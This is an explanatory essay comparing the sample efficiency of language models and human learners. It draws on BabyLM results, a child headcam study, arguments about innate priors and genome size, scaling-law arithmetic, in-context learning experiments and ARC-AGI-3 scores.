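# Are machine learning systems less sample-efficient than human brains, and will that persist?

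## What is sample efficiency, and how much less data do people need?

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one student passes a French exam after fifty lessons and another passes the same exam after five hundred, the first was ten times as sample-efficient. The term comes from machine learning, but psychologists now debate it too because of language models, the neural networks that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are trained on more text than a person would encounter in tens of thousands of childhoods. Researchers disagree about whether this means the models learn inefficiently or the comparison is unfair.

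A language model processes text as tokens, which average a little less than one English word each, so the two units are interchangeable when comparing amounts of data that differ by a factor of thousands. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, adjustable numbers that people often liken, loosely, to the synapses of a brain. Most of the text is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model predicts text piece by piece and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after every error. Sample efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A developer can get more out of a small dataset by training the model on it hundreds of times, which saves data but uses more computation.

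Saying that people are some number of times more sample-efficient than a machine is meaningless unless we specify what counts as data, what each learner knew at the start, and what performance both must reach. Data could mean words alone, or words plus everything a child sees and touches, and the comparison also depends on whether rereading a page counts as more data. Pretraining normally begins from random parameters, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain.

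Performance is the hardest part to compare. After training, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, can write in dozens of languages and answer exam questions in law and organic chemistry. No adult can do all of that after a lifetime of words, though adults can do many things the model cannot. The ratio of the words a model trains on to the words a person encounters would therefore measure their relative efficiency only if both ended up equally able. A better measure would be the data a model needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the data a person needs to reach the same level. There is no reason to expect that ratio to be the same for grammar as for knowing that wet floors are slippery.

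### Counting the words

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared the number of words a person takes in by adulthood with the amount of data used to train frontier models. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, fifteen hours a day, takes in about 200 million words in eighteen years. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's "close to a million fold" fits the upper part of the range, since a millionfold gap would require 200 trillion tokens.

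*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that large language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children. Frank's upper bound for speech is about a million words a month, for a child in a talkative home, and a young adult who has also read two or three books a week since childhood may have met 400 million words by the age of 20. His lower bound is about 100,000 words a month, for a child in a home with little talk, which gives 6 million words by the age of five and, in his rounding, 30 million by 20. He compares these figures with the training data for GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (a trillion).

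The table divides three sizes of training corpus by four human totals, counting a token as a word.

| Person | Words met | Against 1 trillion tokens | Against 10 trillion | Against 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 170,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Twenty-year-old, little talk and no reading | 30 million | 33,000 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
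| Adult at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, constant reader | 400 million | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Frank and Patel differ mainly because they use different columns of the table. Models from 2020 to 2022 were trained on about as much text as the first column assumes, or slightly less. Current models belong in the other two columns, while people's input has not changed. The choice of person matters almost as much, since the heaviest reader in the table has met nearly seventy times as many words as the five-year-old. The more vivid comparisons are dated because training sets have grown. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* estimates that a human learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a baby listening to 2,000 words a second, day and night,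 until the age of 13. Both work out at roughly a trillion words, which is small for a training set in 2026.

The growth of training corpora also shows why the ratio of a model's training data to a person's language input is a poor measure of sample efficiency. If a developer adds ten trillion tokens of computer code and the model gets better at programming, the ratio rises, but we learn nothing about how much text the model needed to learn grammar. A more informative test is to train a model on only as much language as a child receives and see what it can do.

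### A child's ration of text

A group of linguists and computer scientists has run that experiment every year since 2023 as a competition, the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). The 10 million limit matches the first two to five years of life. The first year's corpus matched what children hear less closely in content than in size, since film subtitles made up 31% of the words and recorded conversation with small children only 5%. The organisers later raised the share of conversation with small children to 29%.

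The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not but differs as little as possible, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Another set of tests, GLUE, covers tasks such as recognising a paraphrase or answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. Models are first fine-tuned for these tasks, which means training their parameters further on a smaller set of examples. A third test, MSGS, trains a model on examples that fit two rules, one grammatical ("the sentence contains an adjective") and one superficial ("the sentence contains the word *the*"), and then checks which rule the model has learned.

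Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both tracks in 2023 with ELC-BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, as the older model BERT does. Each ELC-BERT layer draws on a weighted mix of all earlier layers. They won both again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which alternates between filling in hidden words and predicting the next one. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-BERT scored within 2.5 points of people on BLiMP.

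| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline, 2023 | 10 million / 100 million words | 63 / 75 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 10 million / 100 million words | 80 / 85 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million / 100 million words | 81 / 86 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 |
| One adult's judgements | – | about 89 |
| Adults' judgements pooled | – | 96 |

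Llama 2, a large model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on 20,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT but scored a point lower. The extra text gave no advantage on this measure of grammar, so the ratio of word counts is a very poor measure of how much data learning English grammar requires.

The result is narrower than the first report's headline claim that the winners beat models trained on trillions of words. ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall against 0.71 for Llama 2, but without MSGS, which has a fifth of the weight, Llama 2 would be ahead. Llama 2 won on GLUE, 0.84 to 0.78, although ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for those tasks and Llama 2 saw only examples in its input. The usual human baseline is also weak. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that it measures the agreement of individual paid judges, twenty of them,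 each of whom saw 335 pairs. When the judges' answers are pooled, people score 96%, ten points above GPT-BERT.

Charpentier and Samuel trained ELC-BERT on more than 450 passes through the 100-million-word corpus and more than 2,000 through the smaller one, or about 45 billion and 20 billion words in total. Warstadt and colleagues concede that hundreds of passes are not a plausible model of how a child learns. ELC-BERT is therefore sample-efficient if we count distinct words, but training it takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues found that entries in the 2024 round also scored higher when they used more computation.

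Most ideas borrowed from childhood did not help. Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried a curriculum, feeding the model easy material before hard, and few saw consistent gains. In 2024, curriculum entries scored 3.6 points below the rest after adjustment for other methods, a difference just short of statistical significance. The Transmitter describes one exception, in which Suchir Salhan and collaborators at Cambridge kept the sentences in the same order but changed which words the model had to fill in. It started with nouns and verbs, then moved on to determiners, conjunctions and adjectives, and scores rose in several languages. Three teams entered image-and-text models in 2024 and one did in 2025, but none beat the organisers' own baselines. New architectures, new training objectives and better-chosen text, which have less to do with how children learn, helped more.

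For the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited models to about ten passes through their training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's recipe, GPT-BERT. Retrained under the limit, GPT-BERT averaged up to 63.0 on the accuracy tests, while the best new entry, which borrowed its method from image generators, averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry scored 58.3 to GPT-BERT's 57.3 by focusing training on the words the model had most trouble predicting. The round also let small models learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing, a rough stand-in for a parent, but none of those entries outperformed the models that had only read text.

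The 2026 round keeps the cap but merges the picture and feedback tracks into the main ones, because they had too few entries and weak results. It also adds a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), a collection covering 45 languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best leaderboard scores on each language's version of BLiMP as of 6 May, more than two months before the deadline: 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. It also describes a French-only model that scored 85.97% on a French equivalent. The tests differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the languages, but they make it unlikely that English is the only language whose grammar models can learn from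 about as many words as a child hears.

### One child's headcam

BabyLM's text-only models learn which words go with which other words, but a child also has to learn what words refer to, such as which objects are called "ball". In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that a simple learner could get from real experience. They used video from a camera worn on the head by one child, known as Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

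The model has one network for images and one for words, and both turn their input into points in a shared space. Training moves the points for a frame and an utterance closer together if the two occurred at the same moment, and farther apart if they did not. The training data did not label which object a word referred to, and most utterances are messy evidence of it, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

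The researchers tested the model with a method used in infant laboratories, giving it a word and four pictures and checking which picture it matched to the word. On 22 words, with frames from Sam's own videos as the pictures, the model chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. Accuracy fell to 26.7% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of frames and utterances, so the model had been learning from which sights and words occurred together. With an untrained vision network, it scored 38.0%. CLIP, a model of the same general type that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. A classifier trained on thousands of hand-labelled frames scored 81.6%. The researchers estimated from the amount of labelling it needed that one direct label is worth at least seven natural utterances.

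CLIP trained on about ten thousand times as many examples as the headcam model and scored five points higher on images from Sam's own headcam. On clean pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the headcam model's score dropped to 34.7% and CLIP's rose to 99.4%. The size of the data gap therefore depends on which test counts as knowing a word, and a toddler who knows "ball" can recognize one outside familiar surroundings.

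Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models do not need as much input as they get "in order to make meaningful generalizations". Anna Mao, in a comment for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, called associative learning a solid start that may not be enough for a child to learn a word fully, and noted the model's trouble with unfamiliar scenes. The model had an advantage over children because it received typed transcripts, in which somebody had already divided the speech into words. But it had only a hundredth of Sam's experience and could not act on any of it, whereas children, as the psychologist Caroline Rowland told Lancaster University, crawl towards new toys and point at what interests them. By 18 to 24 months, a child understands about 300 words on average.

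In *EgoBabyVLM*, a larger project using the headcam approach, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of video, including footage from infants and adults, in which speech matches the picture to differing degrees. They start from the premise that models trained on tidy web captions do not carry over to headcam footage, where people mostly talk about things that are out of view or about nothing visible. They have also set a public challenge, with about 3,700 test items drawn from the words in each model's training data.

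### How far short of a child

In 2023 the BabyLM organisers thought models would likely reach human-level scores within the next few years. The best BLiMP result in the 100-million-word track was 86% in both 2023 and 2024. That average doesn't show which constructions models get wrong. Bazin and colleagues reviewed tests of constructions that linguists have long cited as hard to learn from examples alone. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, for example, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first. Small models trained on speech to children tend to rely on word order instead. On a 2026 benchmark of such constructions, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 65% after being retrained on 10 million words. Even with 50 million words, it stayed near chance on forming questions. Bazin and colleagues note that children reach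 adult-like grammar by about age five, after roughly 50 million words.

That evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from GPT-2 and similar plain designs. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-2 scores only 75% on BLiMP, eleven points below GPT-BERT, which might do better on questions too. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) examined models from the 2024 round that learn by filling in hidden words and found that they had learned a wide range of constructions, including hard ones. Still, nobody has yet shown that a model trained on as many words as a child hears can do everything a five-year-old does with a sentence.

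The gap is larger outside grammar. In 2024 the organisers added a two-choice test of everyday knowledge about objects, people and places. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, GPT-BERT, scored 58.4%. Some teams first reported 60 to 70%, but the organisers found that the scoring software was counting ties in the models' favour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the training text may not contain these facts, but a child who has heard the same amount of language still learns them. Models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children on the unwritten rules of conversation, such as saying neither too little nor too much, according to a prize-winning paper at the 2025 workshop.

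The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the input without any change to the parameters. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to use plain prompts instead of fine-tuning in their tests, but gave up because models of this size could not follow them. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the larger BabyLM dataset. Frank observes that a child who has heard far fewer words than that can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

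## Why can people learn from so little?

A child knows far more about the world than a BabyLM model trained on as many words as the child has heard. There are three common explanations. Evolution may give children a head start, their senses may supply data that a word count leaves out, or the brain may get more from each example because it is much larger than a language model.

### What people know before they start

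*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares how people and a neural network learned Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. DeepMind's network trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play online and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. Later programs have learned Atari games from much less play, mostly by using more computation.

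Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to "start-up software", abilities that appear early in infancy. Intuitive physics includes the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist. Intuitive psychology lets a child watching someone play a video game infer that the figure on the screen wants some things and is avoiding others. A reviewer objected that comparing a person with a neural network was unfair, since the person had years of experience with similar problems and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: "People never start completely from scratch". Their argument works whether infants are born with these abilities or learn them in the first months.

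Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that much of people's head start in learning is inborn and that machines need a built-in head start too. His evidence about people includes the finding that newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds. He writes cognition as f(a, r, k, e), a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge and experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, as a blank slate. Marcus replies that its programmers had supplied the rules, the board, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a network layout that recognizes a pattern of stones anywhere on the board.

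Language models have since weakened this argument as it applies to grammar. GPT-BERT learned much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, although nobody built in the categories of noun and verb. But it isn't a blank slate in Marcus's sense, because researchers had spent years selecting designs that learn language well.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Then they made versions with the same layout and solution that looked or handled differently, so that players could no longer use some of their prior knowledge. A different group of 120 people played each main version, without instructions.

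| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Things fall sideways, or the arrow keys are reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
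| Plain blocks sit among decoys | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues are missing at once | 20 |

In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

The experiment shows that people depend on what they already know, but not that they were born knowing it. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful cues are the ones infants master earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months.

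Prior knowledge accounts for only part of the gap between people and programs. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trying actions and getting rewards for good results, needed about 4 million either way. The change of graphics cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even the 600-fold figure doesn't measure raw learning ability, because the players could still rely on their knowledge of gravity and arrow keys. No program of the time could finish the larger game, so the 20 minutes can't be compared with a program's time.

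Prior assumptions can also mislead. When Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in the empty parts of a game with a princess in it, people went straight to the princess, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, found a similar pattern when they taught made-up categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image-recognition network. Both saw six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. When shape defined the category and the pictures were easy to compare, children given one labelled pair identified every member, while the network scored 53%. When size defined it and the pictures were hard to compare, children scored 48% even with all six pairs labelled, and the network scored 100%. Only about eight children took part in each condition, and the network,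 unlike the children, was told whether unlabelled pairs matched. Still, how quickly the children learned depended on whether the category suited their bias towards shape.

### What fits in a genome

Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that evolution did much of the learning for us. He describes two nested loops, an outer one in which evolution shapes the brain over generations and an inner one in which each animal learns during its life. Colts, for example, walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. An artificial network has to do the work of both loops during training, so a comparison with one child's lifetime leaves out most of the data that shaped the child.

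All of this inheritance has to pass through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. But specifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need about 600,000 times as much space as the genome has. Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is short but can lay out a network of any size.

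On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel uses the same limit to argue that evolution can't have been our pretraining. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so whatever corresponds to them in a person must come mostly from experience. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what a learner is trying to improve. In animals these could include drives such as curiosity. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, a program with a built-in reward for curiosity finished the small game in about 4 million steps, while a standard program had not come close after 10 million. Such a drive takes very little code to specify, so it could easily fit in a genome.

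However, a small genome can also carry specific skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small neural network as a "genome" for a much larger one. The small network takes labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large one from it, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. A genome of 1,973 parameters produced a network of 636,010 parameters that recognized 94% of handwritten digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself classified 76% correctly before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

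The photograph networks started out more accurate than randomly initialized networks but then improved along the same curve. Results on new tasks were mixed. Starting from the digit genome slowed learning on clothing pictures. The photograph genome cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but copying the full set of trained weights did equally well. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the direct copy in 4.8. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose units feed back into one another, and reports that the compressed versions performed as well as directly trained ones.

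These experiments weaken the claim that the genome is too small to pass on skills, but the networks are tiny and their compression falls far short of 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues also acknowledge that their method writes what a network has learned back into its genome, which evolution cannot do. Inherited skills can't explain why people learn algebra or driving quickly, since both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them directly. An inherited way of learning explains those better.

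### What the senses add

Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI lab for 12 years, argues that children get plenty of data. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^15 bytes. A language model's training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 2 × 10^13 bytes, roughly a fiftieth as much.

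Twenty megabytes a second is too high. It assumes that each of about two million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second. Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives only a million bits a second, of which 10,000 reach the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal. The table applies each rate to LeCun's 16,000 hours, counting one eye for the two lower estimates because both eyes see much the same scene.

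| Estimate | Megabytes a second | Terabytes by age four | Against 10 trillion tokens | Against 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 | 1,150 | 58 times as much | 6 times as much |
| Koch and colleagues | 1.25 | 72 | 4 times as much | a third as much |
| *The restless brain* | 0.125 | 7 | a third as much | 4% as much |

LeCun has since lowered his figure. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he now puts both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes (100 terabytes). By the table's middle estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more data than a model trained on 10 trillion tokens but less than one trained on 100 trillion.

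Bytes are a crude measure of how much there is to learn, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. LeCun accepts that vision is redundant but thinks it is full of information about how objects move and fall. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood is equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is still 100 times as many as a hundred billion.

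Patel's main reply is that people who lack a sense are just as intelligent. Someone born blind receives none of the data in the table, and deaf people who communicate by signing and reading, he says, take in far fewer than 200 million words. He cites no studies, but if he is right, the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. Other kinds of experience might still matter, because a blind child handles objects, moves around and asks questions. People born deafblind would be a stronger test, since they have even less sensory input. But their case is harder to interpret, because the conditions that cause deafblindness at birth often also affect the brain, and many deafblind children get little access to language.

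Sensory experience seems to matter little for learning grammar, since BabyLM models learn much of it from text alone. It could matter more for the everyday knowledge those models lack. For example, a child can learn that wet floors are slippery by slipping on one.

### The size of the brain

The brain may need few examples because it is so big. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger language models reached the same error with less text. This finding differs from the traditional view, which Zador describes, that larger networks need more data because a network with many parameters can memorize its examples without learning the pattern behind them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued from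 results like Kaplan's that making networks bigger would bring more general abilities and more efficient learning.

A scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, lets us estimate how much data the extra size would save. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it with their Chinchilla model in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set were, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that these constants fit the original data poorly, and corrected them to about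 0.35 and 0.37.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D. A compute-optimal model divides a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data in the way that gives the lowest error. At that point, raising N by 1% reduces the error as much as raising D by 1%, which means that a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to that whole sum without raising the error. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

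(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This limit is a factor of 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, close to Patel's figure of about 10. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would save less, about a factor of four. The gap in words is at least 50,000-fold, so under this formula size explains very little of it. The number of parameters a synapse is worth doesn't matter, because the limit already assumes infinitely many.

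Greater size would improve data efficiency most for small models, which developers often train far beyond the compute-optimal point because they are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size term is two to five times as large as the data term, depending on the constants. An infinitely large model could match its performance with 55 to 170 times less text.

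These figures apply to one way of training, in which a standard language model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text that it reads about once. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to an infinitely large model, or to a dataset as small as a person's 200 million words, is a long extrapolation. Taken literally, the formula implies that an infinitely large model that read those words once would predict text worse than a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. Another training method could have different constants, and even a modest increase in b would greatly reduce the data needed to reach a low error. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Perhaps evolution found a better learning algorithm or better drives, or a child's experience teaches more per word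 than web text does.

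## Do trained models learn new tasks as quickly as people?

Most of the comparisons so far are between a person and a network that starts from random parameters. An adult learning a new card game can draw on decades of earlier learning, so it is fairer to compare them with a model that has finished pretraining. Such a model can learn in context, from examples in its input. This is fast, sometimes faster than human learning, but what the model learns is lost once the examples leave its input. Fine-tuning has lasting effects, but it is slow and brittle.

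### Learning from the input

Each layer of a language model uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier words in the input, so examples in a prompt change the intermediate values the model uses to compute its answer. If the input gives three invented words with their plurals, the model can form the plural of a fourth. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that attention carries out something close to ordinary training within a single pass through the network, but other researchers dispute this.

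An essay on the forum LessWrong argues that in-context learning is fast in the same way as human learning. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once. The essay compares this with a child who can learn the word "zebra" from a single sighting because they already know about animals and stripes. It treats pretraining as the equivalent of childhood, so a comparison with an adult learning something new should count only what the model learns afterwards. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied to the essay at length.

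Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested how much a model learns from one example in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. In their number game, a player sees up to four numbers that share a hidden property and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 share it. Bazigaran and Sohn gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its answers with existing data from people. Given a single number such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, such as multiples of five, while o1-mini rarely accepted anything but the number itself.

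The researchers also compared people and o1-mini with a Bayesian model, which assigns prior probabilities to many possible rules and ranges, updates them on the examples, and averages over the possibilities that remain. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), people were 0.36 from the Bayesian model and o1-mini was 0.56. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close as people did. o1-mini's answers best fitted a version of the Bayesian model with no priors, which picks whichever concept makes the examples most likely, such as "15 and nothing else" when the only example is 15.

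However, a single example of 15 doesn't make "multiples of five" the right answer. The study measures whether a model shares people's assumptions more than how well it reasons. Also, o1-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland used a task with right answers. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. Learners saw true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and found out after each answer whether they were right. They were then tested on statements with the names reversed (if Lincoln is better than Einstein, is Einstein worse than Lincoln?) or on people further apart in the ranking.

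Three open models from 2024 or earlier passed 90% on the original statements within two repetitions when their input included the statements shown earlier. People needed ten repetitions, and the models needed 35 when fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models recalled every original statement but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Over the whole test they scored 73 to 79%, depending on how far the ranking clashed with expectations, while people scored 86 to 90%. The human average excludes 18 of the 72 participants because they had not learned the statements well enough.

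In-context learning did better than fine-tuning but still fell short of people, because the models relied on their expectation that Einstein would beat Elvis Presley at chess. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the whole ranking as a single list, it answered almost perfectly. More than half of the people had built such a list in their heads while learning, without being told to. By the test, about two thirds were using one, and they scored roughly ten points higher than the rest.

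Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, may well write out such a list for themselves. The fine-tuning result is harder to dismiss, because a model that learns only in context loses what it has learned when the input is cleared. Developers can add reversed and reworded versions of each fact to the training data, but then the model needs many examples to learn what a person learns from one.

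### Learning the rules of a new game

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC series of tests, built his definition of intelligence around learning of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formula averages over many tasks, but for a single task that a system has mastered it comes down to this:

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

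The numerator is large when the task is very different from anything the system has seen before. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games gets a low value because those games make the denominator very large.

In the first two ARC tests, the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples on coloured grids. The third, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small computer games, each with a 64-by-64 grid and a handful of moves. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment how things move and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so that players could rely only on basic ideas like solid objects, symmetry and gravity.

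The score does count actions against a human baseline. For each level,

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who finish the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking between moves is free. Chollet and colleagues, in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equate this kind of efficiency with learning efficiency.

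In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The squaring makes low scores look even lower. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with 2.6 times as many actions as a person, would score 1%, though that score would also reflect its failure on the other four levels.

Six months later, scores were much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports the 100% score.

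The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows long. OpenAI had already found that these two changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Neither change gives the model any hint about the games, unlike a strategy that researchers wrote by hand after seeing some of the public games. That strategy took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. People also keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapted setup is the better comparison with a human player.

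On that setup GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many actions. ARC Prize had expected models to still need much more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. So a frontier model now needs less experience to work out the rules of a small, self-contained game than a typical person who solves it does. But the model was more expensive, since the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

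The result is less clear as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only experience inside the game, not what came before it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two tests. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include the code that matches numbers to colours. The third test's private games are deliberately unlike its public ones, so a model can't succeed just by memorising the public games, but it could still have practised on thousands of computer-generated games of the same general type. Human testers bring experience too, though few can have played thousands of games without instructions.

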